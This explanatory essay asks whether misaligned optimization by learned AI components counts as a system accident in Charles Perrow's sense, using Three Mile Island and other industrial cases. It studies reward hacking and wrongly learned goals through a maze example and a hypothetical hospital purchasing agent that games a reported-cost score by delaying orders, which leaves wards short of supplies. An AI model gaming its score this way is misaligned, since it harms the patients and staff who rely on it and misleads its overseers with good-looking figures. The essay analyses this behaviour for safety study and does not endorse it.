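# Does misaligned optimization fit the definition of a system accident?

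## What is a system accident, and what is misaligned optimization?

A system accident happens when several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea, which he also called a "normal accident", after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. In artificial intelligence, misaligned optimization is the consistent, effective pursuit of a goal that a system's makers did not intend, by a part of the system that learned its behaviour from training. Both terms describe harm that nobody planned, but Perrow focused on the connections among parts that may be nearly harmless individually, while misaligned optimization concerns the goal of a single part. Whether misaligned optimization can produce system accidents depends on exactly how each term is defined.

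### Failures, complexity and coupling

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged 1999) defines a system accident as the "unanticipated interaction of multiple failures", as quoted in a 1985 review in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law. Perrow studied organizations and had explained them mainly through power. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he recalled that when he took on a position paper about Three Mile Island in 1979, he quickly decided that something else was at work there, namely the plant's complexity and the tightness of its internal connections. He published an article on the accident in 1981.

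Perrow uses "failure" broadly. In *Normal Accidents* (1999), it can occur in any of six places, which he abbreviates as DEPOSE: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. Even an instrument that works exactly as designed can count as a failure if the design was bad. Perrow assumed that nothing people design, build and run is perfect, which is why they add safeguards such as backup equipment, buffers and alarms, and why most small failures do no harm. But occasionally, according to his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, two or more failures, even small ones, combine in a way that people could not foresee when designing the system, writing procedures or training operators, and the combination defeats the safeguards. His everyday example in the book is a bad morning on which buses, generators, coffee and a loaned key unexpectedly turn out to be connected.

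*Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) says that a normal accident may have a single source, provided that the source leads to further events that nobody anticipated and that people often could not have imagined. The wording in his later book requires several failures. Counting the further events as failures too would reconcile the two, but the difference can matter a great deal when an accident starts from one fault.

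Interactive complexity is the property that lets failures combine in this way, and Perrow attributed it to the system as a whole, not to any part or operator. Most interactions in any system are what he called linear, meaning that the steps follow the planned order or are at least easy to see. A crane operator who sees the hook give way above a boiler knows what is about to happen, even though no plan includes it. Complex interactions occur through connections that nobody intended, or that a designer intended but people rarely encounter and have forgotten. Operators cannot see these interactions or cannot understand them in time. Perrow listed the conditions that lead to them, including parts that are close together, a shared component on which several others depend, feedback loops, controls that affect one another, instruments that measure indirectly, and processes that nobody fully understands.

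*Normal Accidents* illustrates system accidents with the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*. Travelling up the Mississippi near New Orleans, the ship grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place and at the wrong depth. The wreck cut the hull just where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it and made it flow faster, until enough had collected to leak past a shaft seal into the engine room. The heat there evaporated the oil into an explosive gas, and a spark ignited it. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions, and shut it again, believing that the oil was still giving off gas. The explosions in fact came from three small, supposedly empty gas tanks, which had been stored in a sensible place just inside the door and had burst in the heat.

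Complexity in this sense is a matter of degree and has little to do with sophistication. Perrow classed the manufacture of fighter planes as linear, though it is far from simple, and universities as complex, though they need no advanced machinery. He cautioned that even in the most complex systems, the planned and visible interactions far outnumber the others.

Tight coupling is a separate property that determines what happens after something goes wrong. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, its steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Any buffers have to be designed in, and a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. A loosely coupled system gives people time to improvise with whatever resources they have, so a disturbance tends to stay where it began. A university, for example, can find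 a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a mistaken decision. A system's coupling can also change. According to *Accidents, Normal*, air traffic control was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes put some room between aircraft.

Perrow drew the two properties as the axes of a chart and placed kinds of enterprise on it by judgement.

| | Mostly linear interactions | Many complex interactions |
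|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools | Universities, government agencies with many goals |

System accidents threaten mainly the enterprises in the upper right cell, where complexity makes failures interact in unexpected ways and tight coupling spreads them through the system. A dam belongs in the upper left because engineers can follow its failure at every stage, even if they cannot stop it or keep it from bringing down other parts. Perrow calls this a component failure accident, in which one or more failures lead to harm along a sequence that people anticipated. Both types can involve many broken parts, so the difference is whether anyone could have foreseen and followed how the failures interacted.

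Perrow held that component failure accidents are far more common than system accidents and that people could prevent them. He called system accidents "normal" because a system with both properties will have one sooner or later, not because they are common. Dying is normal in the same sense, though each of us does it only once. He drew hard conclusions from this about which technologies a society should build.

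### Three Mile Island

The model case is the Three Mile Island accident, which Perrow started from. In that type of reactor, one circuit of high-pressure water carries heat from the radioactive core to a second circuit, whose water turns to steam and drives the turbine. On March 28, 1979, perhaps a cupful of water leaked from seals in the equipment that purifies the second circuit. According to Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a course summary of Perrow's book, the leak probably caused a false signal that stopped the second circuit's pumps. The turbine shut down. Emergency pumps started, as they should, but they pushed against valves that somebody had closed for maintenance two days earlier and not reopened. The control panel had two lights for those valves, but a repair tag hung over one of them, and nobody discovered the mistake for eight minutes.

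The core's heat now had nowhere to go. Control rods dropped in and stopped the chain reaction, but the core kept producing heat, and the pressure in the first circuit rose until a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light on the panel indicated to the operators that it had closed, because the light registered only that the command to close had been sent. About 32,000 gallons of coolant, about a third of the core's capacity, drained through the valve over 140 minutes.

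The four failures, all within the first thirteen seconds, were the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Perrow noted in *Accidents, Normal* that three had happened before and that the fourth was the failure of the light, a newly installed safety device. The utility had added it after the relief valve failed once before. Operators would have easily handled any one of the four on its own.

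Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misled everyone in the room. Pressure in the core was falling, which suggested a loss of coolant. But the reading was climbing in the pressurizer, a tank whose cushion of steam absorbs shocks in the circuit, and that suggested too much water. No instrument showed the water level in the core directly. The operators had learned to fear the pressurizer filling completely, because shocks can then break the pipes. When high-pressure pumps came on to flood the core with cold water, the operators cut them back, as their training prescribed, which made things worse. Over half of the core melted, and by Perrow's account all of it might have if someone who had just arrived hadn't seen what was wrong about two hours in.

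The President's Commission blamed the Three Mile Island accident mainly on inappropriate action by the operators. Perrow objected that the action was seen as an error only in hindsight. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the same pumps in a similar accident in 1977. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, then wrote a memo urging that plants be warned against doing this. The firm did not act on the memo for months, partly because some of its experts feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer. After Three Mile Island, the firm told operators to leave them on. Within months that instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the rule was changed back to something closer to the old one.

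The memo complicates the word "unanticipated" because it shows that somebody had foreseen the accident. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had also described much of its course in a report that reached the regulator in November 1977 and the manufacturer the next April. Perrow still called the accident unforeseeable, because nothing marked the warning as special. The regulator was receiving about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and on the day of the accident so many alarms sounded that the operators had to switch some off. By "unanticipated", Perrow meant that the people who design and run a system did not expect the accident given what they knew as they worked, and a memo in a file does not change what they know. Not everyone has accepted his reading of the case. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, reopened the question and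 presented a rival explanation of major accidents alongside Perrow's.

### Where Perrow drew the line

Perrow applied his broad concept sparingly. In *Accidents, Normal* he reviewed the famous disasters since 1984, which were the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and wrote that none was truly a system accident. In each, designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes, and all four were clearly avoidable. In *Getting to Catastrophe* he also excluded the 2011 disaster at Fukushima and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The utility at Fukushima had admitted that it knew about the earthquake and tsunami dangers and chose to ignore them. Complexity and coupling had aided these accidents, he said, but had not caused them. The financial crash of 2008 did not fit either, since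 risk assessors, investors and government agencies had issued warnings for years while firms gamed the system for profit.

Perrow's 2012 definition of a normal accident starts from the condition that "everyone tries very hard to play safe". The encyclopedia entry is stricter about the purest case, in which there is no pressure to produce and no one, including the designers, has done anything seriously wrong, so the cause lies in the characteristics of the system.

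Three Mile Island does not quite meet that standard. Perrow conceded that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, and he noted that the plant had left three auxiliary pumps out of service in violation of federal rules. But he was alarmed by the thought that even a conscientious company would eventually have had an accident there. His verdicts make most sense if the test is whether the accident could still have happened without the negligence. He thought the accidents at Bhopal and Fukushima could not have, but that the one at Three Mile Island could, because the plant would still have had its small failures and the hidden connections between them.

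Perrow's definition of an accident also excludes harm that a system does in its ordinary running. He left "run of the mill pollution" out of his count of victims, and the 1985 review criticized him for it, since slow environmental damage falls outside his definition. According to Ohio University's summary, the damage from burning fossil fuels is excluded because it is diffuse and happens by design. Perrow's theory also covers only accidents that start from failures. Other writers on safety do not limit themselves this way, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* points out that parts can interact unsafely even when none of them has failed.

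### Misaligned optimization

Most software follows rules written by a programmer, but a learned component gets its behaviour from training. It contains a large set of adjustable numbers, which at first produce more or less arbitrary output. The makers give it many example situations and a way of scoring what it does in them. A training procedure then changes the numbers slightly, a great many times, in whatever direction raises the score. Nobody writes down how to do the task, and the procedure keeps whatever behaviour scores well, regardless of why it does.

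This leaves room for the result to drift from what the makers wanted, and it can drift at two points.

The score used in training can differ from what the makers intended. Suppose *U* is how well an outcome serves their purpose and *S* is the score it receives. Training raises the average of *S* over the example situations, and it affects *U* only to the extent that the two are related. They usually rise together for the kinds of behaviour the makers had in mind when they wrote the score. This can fail for behaviour they didn't consider, and the harder a training procedure searches, the more likely it is to find such behaviour. For example, a program trained on the number of customer complaints it closes may learn to close complaints without settling them, which raises *S* and lowers *U*. Scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture is usually called reward hacking.

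The learned goal can also differ from the score, even when the score is exactly right. For example, a program might earn a point for reaching the exit of a maze, and in every training maze the exit might happen to lie under a green sign. Going to the exit and going to the green sign then earn identical scores in training, so the program may learn either goal. If it learned to seek the sign, then in a maze where the sign hangs somewhere else it will walk past the exit to the sign, even though it can solve mazes as well as before. Its makers could not have prevented this by improving the score, because the score was already correct. They would have needed different training mazes.

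Here, a component has a "goal" if its actions across many situations tend toward the same outcome, and if it finds another way there when the usual one is blocked. It can have a goal without having feelings or awareness. It also need not scheme, meaning hide its aims from the people overseeing it. The maze program does not hide its aims and is unaware that anyone wanted a different outcome.

The definition of misaligned optimization does require coherence. A program that orders too much stock on one attempt and too little on the next, with no pattern, makes errors that may be serious, but it isn't pursuing anything by making them. If it orders too little every time, and finds new ways to do so when someone blocks the old ones, its errors all point the same way and serve a common end. Researchers can measure part of this difference as error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies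 from one attempt to the next instead of repeating in the same direction. The share is near one when the errors are scattered and near zero when the model keeps making the same mistake. One would expect a share near zero from a component with a wrong goal, though a merely ignorant component could show it too. The pursuit also has to be effective, because a component that rarely achieves its wrong goal does little harm by pursuing it.

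Suppose a hospital trains a learned system, the purchasing agent, to buy gloves, saline and other supplies. Its makers want the hospital to spend less on the same care, so they score the agent on the cost in the accounts at the end of each reporting period. The accounts record a purchase on the day it is ordered. The agent can often lower the reported cost by finding better prices, but it can also do so by holding orders until the next period, which takes less work. Over many rounds, training rewards postponement, and the agent comes to pursue low reported cost instead of low real cost. It delays orders toward the end of every period. Wards run short of gloves and saline, nurses borrow from one another, and occasionally a patient waits for treatment because supplies have run out. The postponed cost appears in the next period, so the agent postpones again. Yet every part of the arrangement,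 including the agent, works as built. The ordering software transmits every order the agent places, the suppliers deliver on time, and the accounts record each purchase on the correct day.

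## Does a learned component pursuing the wrong goal meet each part of the definition?

Perrow defines a system accident as an accident in which more than one thing failed, the failures interacted, and nobody anticipated the interaction. On the narrow reading, the purchasing agent's behaviour has to meet every part of this definition by itself, leaving aside the people and safeguards around it.

### Is there an accident at all?

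According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on classic works about organizations, Perrow reserved "accident" for events that damage a system so badly that nobody can use it again. In an "incident," a shutdown or some other remedy saves the system and routine work resumes. He probably didn't mean to be this strict, since he wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that several close calls at nuclear plants appeared to have been system accidents. His cases better fit a looser definition, in which a local failure becomes an accident when it spreads and disrupts or damages the larger system.

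The agent doesn't clearly do even that. It places orders all year, its figures look excellent, and the hospital stays open. When a reactor core melts, the failure is obvious because the plant stops generating electricity, but a component with the wrong goal can produce more than ever by the measure its makers track.

The agent has disrupted the system's output if that output is patient care, but not if it is savings. A ward without saline can't provide some of its care, so the damage has spread there from purchasing. Care is the more sensible choice of output, since a hospital buys supplies in order to treat people. However, the disruption is mild and a rushed delivery would end it, so the shortages look more like a series of incidents than an accident.

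Engineers who define accidents by loss avoid this difficulty. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a paper on why engineering projects fail, uses a definition in which an accident is an undesired and unplanned event that causes at least a specified level of loss. A delayed treatment that injures a patient meets this definition even if the hospital is otherwise running well. The paper calls such events "system accidents" when they directly cause death, injury or damage to property, and it does not require several failures. A safety engineer and a reader of Perrow could therefore agree on everything that happened but disagree about whether the agent caused a system accident.

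Perrow excludes pollution as harm that happens "by design", which raises a harder problem. The phrase comes from Ohio University's *Book Review*, not from Perrow. A power company doesn't want its smoke to make people ill, but it knows that generating electricity from coal produces smoke, and it keeps burning coal.

Like the smoke, the agent's shortages come from normal operation rather than a breakdown, but at first the makers don't know about them. After a few reporting periods, somebody will probably notice that the wards run short whenever the books are about to close. If the hospital keeps the agent anyway because the savings look good, the shortages become a known harm that somebody has accepted, as the smoke is. Behaviour that was once a candidate for an accident could then fall outside Perrow's subject without any change in the agent.

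### What has failed?

"Failure" has at least three senses, which an aircraft's spoilers can illustrate. Spoilers are panels on the wings that rise after landing to help the aircraft brake. Ladkin (1999), on classifying the causes of aircraft accidents, explains that the Airbus A320's spoilers deploy when the crew has armed them and switches on the landing gear register the aircraft's weight. Suppose that one day they stay flat. A switch may have jammed, which is a malfunction, since a part that used to work has stopped working. Or a programming error may keep the spoilers down in a situation where the written specification requires them to rise. The spoilers have then failed to meet their specification, although nothing has broken, because the error was there when the airline bought the aircraft. Or the spoilers may have met their specification but failed to do what the engineers intended.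 This could happen if the landing was so gentle that the switches registered no weight, and the engineers who wrote the specification never thought of such a landing.

Ladkin calls a departure from the specification a design or implementation error, and a fault in the specification a specification error. He complains that investigators of computer failures habitually look for hardware or software faults and overlook faults in the requirements.

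The purchasing agent has not malfunctioned. Nobody wrote rules for how it should order, so whether it has failed to meet a specification depends on what counts as the specification. The agent meets it very well if the specification is the score, but fails if it is what the makers intended, which was to spend less on the same care. The maze program that learned to walk to the green sign fails by both standards in a new maze. So a wrong score and a wrongly learned goal are different failures to an engineer, though both are failures to do what the makers intended.

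Perrow used "failure" broadly enough to include bad design, such as the misleading light at Three Mile Island, so it is easy to say that something has failed when a learned component pursues the wrong goal. Ladkin reaches a similar result by arguing that a system's specification is one of its components, which makes a wrong specification a faulty component.

By Perrow's standard, the agent's score is a badly designed part, so the agent meets the requirement for a failure. The objection is that counting bad design as failure makes the requirement too easy to meet. Any design could have been different, so if every design with a bad result is a failure, every harmful event contains one and the requirement excludes nothing. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what earlier disasters can teach people who build AI, many accidents happen even when everything in a system works as intended.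 The paper draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose theory does not need failures. That position is tidier than Perrow's, but it does not change what he counts as a failure.

### One failure or several?

Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, holds that a catastrophe always requires multiple failures, because a single one cannot get through all the layers of defence around a complex system. If he is right, any serious harm from the agent would mean that several things had failed. But most of those failures would be in the safeguards around the agent, which the narrow reading leaves out. His claim is also about heavily defended systems, and a hospital that hands its purchasing to a learned system and checks only the total cost has very few layers of defence.

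The agent delays hundreds of orders, but these delays are a single failure because they all come from the same goal. Similarly, a clock that is ten minutes slow has one fault, even though it is wrong every time somebody looks at it. If the hospital blocked one way of delaying orders, the agent would tend to find another.

It is more promising to count the faults in the design. The makers scored the agent on recorded cost, the accounts record a purchase on the day it is ordered, and the score ignores shortages on the wards. If the accounts had charged supplies to the period in which the wards used them, or if the score had penalized shortages, the agent would have gained little by delaying orders. This resembles Perrow's pattern, in which each failure is minor and only the combination does harm, except that recording purchases by order date is ordinary bookkeeping that had caused no problems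 for years. It looks like a failure only after one knows about the gloves. Perrow objected when the commission on Three Mile Island used hindsight to call the operators' action an error, so it would be odd to apply his theory by using hindsight to count the bookkeeping as a second failure.

### Do the failures interact?

In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins quotes a clear case of interacting failures from the book, a fire on an airliner. The plane was flying at 35,000 feet over Iowa at night when a bundle of wires chafed. Normally that would cause a short circuit and blow a fuse. But the bundle chafed where it passed behind a coffee maker, and one wire shorted to the machine, sending enough current through the bundle to burn the insulation off several other wires. A circuit breaker in the luggage compartment should have cut the power but did not, although it worked in later tests.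 The bundle also carried wiring to the cockpit, so the warning lights did not come on. The crew could not dump fuel and had to land 21,000 pounds overweight, without landing flaps or reverse thrust. The brakes caught fire and failed, and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

The interaction between the coffee maker and the landing flaps is complex in Perrow's sense because nobody who installed the coffee maker intended to connect them. Similarly, in the purchasing agent's case, nobody at the hospital planned the link between the closing date of the accounts and the supply of gloves on a ward. The agent learned to wait because the two design choices together rewarded waiting, which neither would have done alone.

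Once the agent has learned to wait, however, the order goes out late, the delivery arrives late, and the shelf is empty, which is a linear sequence in Perrow's sense. In the airliner, the bad wire and the dead breaker made each other worse during the flight, whereas the scoring rule and the bookkeeping rule combined during training and left the hospital with one component that delays orders. Perrow's cases do not settle whether a combination that shaped a component during its development counts as an interaction in the system that later uses it.

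The answer also depends on where one draws the boundaries between parts. Ladkin gives the example of two flight-control computers on the A320, each waiting for a message from the other before it sends its own. Both will wait forever, though neither has failed. He classifies this as an interaction failure only because he lists the computers as separate parts. An investigator who listed them as a single part would record a component failure. Ladkin doubts that any part is indivisible. Even a pilot can be divided further, since her lapse of attention may come from a heart attack. Likewise, an investigator could treat the purchasing agent and the accounts as two parts that interact badly or as one poorly designed purchasing system.

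*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* raises the same problem for Perrow's whole theory, arguing that people can potentially define a system so that there was or was not a normal accident. The definition can still be useful, but anyone who applies it has to choose the parts before looking for interactions and say which interactions they mean. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a civilizational disaster, sets this as a condition for applying Perrow's theory to any particular AI system. In the agent's behaviour alone, the only interaction is the link between the score and the accounts, which is a weak basis for calling the result a system accident.

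### Did anyone anticipate it?

People who train AI systems know that reward hacking happens. Grey and Segerie (2025) list it among the dangers of AI in their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, and note that current systems already show early examples. A designer who trains a purchasing agent on a single number therefore can't claim that nobody had imagined it raising the number the wrong way. But the designer can't say in advance which wrong way the agent will find. It might buy thinner gloves, move costs into another department's budget, or wait for the books to close before buying.

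General knowledge of this kind can't make an accident "anticipated" in Perrow's sense. He predicted in 1984 that systems with the two properties would have system accidents, so otherwise every one since then would have been anticipated and none would fit his definition. A case in *Normal Accidents* also supports this. The start-up procedure at a chemical plant assumed that lowering the pressure of the fuel gas would directly affect the temperature of the gas leaving a unit called the reformer. This was untrue over part of the pressure range, so an operator who watched only the temperature could easily misjudge the pressure. After a catastrophic failure at the plant, one of its engineers presented a paper that attributed the event to a lack of operating experience and an incomplete understanding of the equipment. A listener replied that the older plants were no better and that "runaways will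 take place". Perrow still used the case to illustrate unexpected interactions, even though the industry expected runaways.

Postponement, though, is a familiar trick. Departments with annual budgets often hold back purchases until the new year, and an accountant who knew how the agent was scored could have predicted that it would do the same. Perrow did not count accidents that came from large, avoidable mistakes, and failing to consult an accountant was at least avoidable. He also wrote that the interactions in a system accident are generally, if not always, both unexpected and incomprehensible for some critical period. Here, someone could understand the problem in an afternoon by sorting the agent's orders by date.

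If the task were less familiar, the failure would be more likely to count as unanticipated. Perrow observed that people who run processes that transform materials, such as those in chemical plants, generally know what works but sometimes do not know why, and that small failures are especially likely to spread unexpectedly in such systems. Training a learned component is similar, because its makers can see that the score has gone up without knowing what the component has learned to do. If the agent were designing drugs or running a power grid, an accountant could not have told them what to expect.

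| Part of the definition | In favour | Against | Result for the agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident | Care on the wards suffers | Purchasing never stops, and the harm comes from ordinary running | Doubtful, and no once the hospital knows and accepts the harm |
| A failure | The makers' intention goes unmet, and Perrow counts bad design | Nothing malfunctions, and the agent scores well | Yes, in Perrow's broad sense |
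| Multiple failures | The score and the accounts each contribute | One goal produces every late order | Probably not |
| Interaction | Nobody meant to link the accounts to the glove supply | The link formed in training, and the harm then follows an ordinary sequence | Depends on how one divides the system |
| Unanticipated | Nobody can say in advance what form the behaviour will take | The general kind is well known, and an accountant could have guessed this form | Depends on the task |

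### Who must not have wanted the outcome?

Perrow's definition does not mention intent. It had little need to, since nobody at Three Mile Island was trying to melt the core. Writers on AI, however, often classify disasters by intent. In one common scheme, a disaster is misuse if a person wanted the bad outcome, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its makers did not, and an accident if it happened through error and the people in charge did not want it. If these categories are exclusive, harm caused by a misaligned agent is by definition not an accident.

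But the agent is pursuing low reported cost, not shortages, and whether a shelf is full or empty makes no difference to that goal. Some people use "accident" for just this situation, where an AI causes harm that is irrelevant to it while doing something else. On that usage, a misaligned agent can cause accidents all the time, and the word stops applying only if the agent aims at the harm itself. This describes the agent's relation to the gloves more accurately than the three-way scheme does. But it is little help in judging how dangerous the agent is, because the shortages will come back every period as reliably as if the agent were seeking them.

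"Accident" is also used more widely, to mean anything that a system's operators did not want to happen. Misalignment is one kind of accident in this sense, and the agent's shortages plainly qualify. But the wider sense requires neither several failures nor any interaction between them, so describing misaligned AI as an "accident risk" does not imply that its failures are system accidents in Perrow's sense.

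Sorting cases by who wanted the outcome is also difficult when several parties' choices contribute to it. Suppose the hospital's finance director discovers what the agent is doing but keeps it because she likes the year-end figures, knowing that the wards will run short. The shortages now depend on both the agent's goal and her decision. To the patients, and to a regulator who approved such agents in good faith, the result may still look like an accident. The labels still seem useful, because "misalignment" identifies something the makers could fix whatever the director does. But labels for contributing causes can apply together, so showing that a case involved misalignment does not rule out that it was also an accident.

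*The AI Risk Spectrum* separates misalignment from accidents but allows them to combine. Grey and Segerie list misuse, misalignment and systemic risks as the three main causes of harm from AI. They class accidents, competitive pressure, corporate indifference and coordination failures as "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of harm more likely and more severe. Much like Perrow, they describe accidents as happening despite good intentions when complex systems interact in unexpected ways. Misalignment occurs when AI systems "work exactly as programmed" and pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted. On this scheme the agent's behaviour is misalignment and not an accident, but amplifiers can make the resulting harm more likely and more severe. Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to combine several factors, and they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many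 of which did not fit neatly into a single category.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses Perrow's theory in a similar way, to explain how organizations can fail even without misaligned AI. It adds that these failures can lead to other dangers, as when weak permissions widen a system's access or a poor evaluation misses dangerous behaviour. In both works, the interacting failures are mostly in the organization around the AI system, not in the goal the system pursues.

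## Do the failures around the component, or the parts inside it, make up the interacting system?

When a hospital hands its purchasing to a learned component, the wide reading counts as one system both the component and the hospital staff who wrote its score, tested it, approved it and monitored it afterwards. Under Perrow's definition, this system has far more failures and connections to consider than the component alone. The system can also be defined more narrowly, as the parameters inside the component, or extended to include other components that interact with it.

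Perrow accepted that people could "argue interminably over the dividing line between part, unit, and subsystem". Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) quote this remark in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* and recommend repeating the analysis with several different boundaries. Their example is an AI system in a chemical plant, whose output could be a signal in the software, the current from a controller, the movement of a valve, the flow of a fluid or a change in a reaction downstream. Someone who looks at only one of these may miss the consequences of the others. The purchasing agent's output could likewise be an order in a file, a late delivery or a patient who waits. The least arbitrary boundary probably includes everything the hospital relies on to keep its wards supplied.

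### The hospital as the system

The case for the wide reading is strongest if the hospital is careful, because Perrow excluded accidents caused by large, avoidable mistakes. Suppose the makers tested the agent on two years of purchasing records, which contained orders and prices but no shelf counts, so the test could not reveal a shortage. The agent did well, and a committee approved it. The hospital also installed a monitor to warn staff when a ward reported running out of an item. The storeroom manager had counted the shelves every week, but stopped because the monitor seemed to make counting unnecessary. But whenever a ward ran short, its nurses borrowed from the ward next door and reported nothing. At the end of one period every ward ran low at once, so none could lend to another, and the hospital ran out of saline in an afternoon.

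This looks very much like one of Perrow's cases. Nobody had thought of a connection between the nurses' helpfulness and the monitor's silence. Borrowing had also used up the slack between wards, so a system that still seemed loosely coupled had become tightly coupled. The flawed score, the incomplete test, the monitor's rule and the abandoned counts are all failures in Perrow's broad sense, and each looks minor by itself.

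There are reasons to expect failures around an AI component. Williams and Yampolskiy note that operators pay less attention to a system, and understand it less, as it becomes more automated. They also describe a theory that a good safety record makes organizations complacent, so that they drift toward the edge of acceptable behaviour. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, warns that safety measures can cause accidents, because each one adds parts that may fail quietly or react in unexpected ways, and because people who trust an automatic safeguard may take more risks. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives a different reason to draw the system's boundary widely. It criticizes many approaches to AI for confusing safety with better functionality and ending up pushing responsibility onto front-line developers or consumers. Blaming the saline shortage entirely on the agent's goal would overlook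 the failures around the agent, somewhat like blaming Three Mile Island entirely on its operators.

Still, some of the hospital's failures helped produce the shortage, while others only failed to stop it. We can't separate them by asking whether the shortage would have happened if a given part had worked, because a better test would have kept the agent out of the hospital and a better monitor would have caught it early. Imagining the part missing is more useful. Without the agent, a clerk would have ordered the saline on time. Without the test, the agent would have delayed the same orders, so the test only failed to prevent the harm. The monitor is a less clear case. It produced no shortages, but without it the manager would have kept counting shelves and might have caught them.

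Three Mile Island also had both a safeguard that failed to stop harm and one that caused it. Closed valves kept emergency water out, which left the plant roughly where it would have been with no emergency pumps. The relief valve, also a safeguard, did worse by draining the core's coolant. Perrow counted both as failures, so a safeguard that merely fails to stop harm can still be one of the "multiple failures" in his definition.

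Counting the failures around the component need not make every accident with safeguards a system accident, as long as the failures must interact. Suppose a burglar gets into a shop because the lock is weak, the alarm's battery is dead and the guard is asleep. None of these failures affected another, and this way of getting into a shop is familiar. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a well-known model in which layers of safety are slices of cheese whose holes move around until they line up. The holes can line up without any slice changing another. Perrow's theory classes such cases as component failure accidents. If the hospital's monitor had failed only because its battery was dead, the shortage would have been a component failure accident in which one of the failed components had a wrong goal.

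Failures with a common cause are harder to classify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes a weakness that makes several services fail under similar conditions from a disruption that spreads from one service to another, and notes that simultaneous failures do not demonstrate a cascade. Suppose the hospital had used the accounts for the agent's score, the test and the monitor. All three would have missed the shortages for the same reason. That could count as three failures, or as one failure that occurred in three places. Perrow listed shared components among the conditions that lead to complex interactions, so he might have accepted this as an interaction if nobody had noticed that the safeguards shared a source.

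A single flaw in a score can also do great harm without any further failure to magnify it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proves that the harm is limited if the score is never far wrong. As before, let *S* be the score of a way of buying and *U* how well it serves the hospital, now measured on the same scale. If *S* and *U* never differ by more than a small amount *e*, whatever the agent does, then the way of buying with the highest score is at most 2*e* worse for the hospital than the best one available. This is because the score can overrate the first by at most *e* and underrate the second by at most *e*.

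The difficulty is the phrase "whatever the agent does". The makers may have checked that *S* and *U* stay within three points of each other for ordinary purchases, but the gap is forty points for orders held back until the next period, which they never tested. The agent does try holding orders back during training, and training tends to favour whatever the score overrates. In Perrow's accidents, small failures do great harm by combining, whereas here one failure was already large, though only in a case nobody had checked.

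The borrowing, the monitor and the abandoned counts therefore explain why the shortages went unnoticed for so long and became so bad, but not why orders were late. If the hospital had fixed all three, the agent would have kept delaying orders until somebody replaced it or changed its goal. The saline shortage can still be a system accident on the wide reading, with misaligned optimization as one of the failures that contributed to it.

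### The network as the system

Most learned components of current interest are neural networks. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applies Perrow's framework to them and treats size and opacity as complexity. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. The paper also compares older and newer translation programs. The older ones worked in separate steps, such as labelling the parts of speech, choosing words in the other language and giving them the right endings, and developers could catch errors at each step. Now a single network does the whole job, with no intermediate steps to check. Maas similarly calls such systems opaque, and he adds that operators may not recognize a near-accident, which makes it hard to learn from close calls.

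On a fairly literal reading, a network is tightly coupled too. Typically, each layer passes its result straight to the next in a fixed order, and no operator can step in halfway. If thousands of small adjustments that nobody chose individually produced the purchasing agent's habit of delaying orders, then the habit came from an interaction of parts that nobody planned or could easily inspect. This is the best argument for treating the network itself as a system in Perrow's sense.

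Nothing inside the network has failed. We can say that a relief valve failed because it stayed open when it should have closed. We can't say the same of an individual parameter, because the makers never decided what value it should have. It can be "wrong" only in the sense that the whole network behaves badly, which is the one failure the narrow reading had already found.

Suppose researchers could divide the network into parts with recognizable functions. In the maze program, one group of parameters might detect green signs and another might steer toward whatever the first group detected. When the program walks past the exit to a sign, both groups are working correctly. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss a real case of this kind, in which image classifiers give a wrong answer after somebody changes as little as one pixel. On one explanation they report, the classifiers rely on features that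 people can't see but that do help to identify the object, so a real pattern learned from the training images can still lead to a wrong answer.

An older example in the same work comes closer to a system accident in which no part fails. An adaptive controller is a device that keeps a machine steady while updating its estimates of how the machine responds. After a long stretch of smooth running, the controller has received too little information to keep its estimates accurate, and they drift. The machine then suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing information, the estimates recover, and the machine settles down. Engineers call this "bursting". Designers could not predict it, because it happened only when the controller was running the real machine, and an operator who had never seen it would have found it incomprehensible. Bursting meets every condition in Perrow's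 definition except the failure of a part, unless the design as a whole counts as the part that failed.

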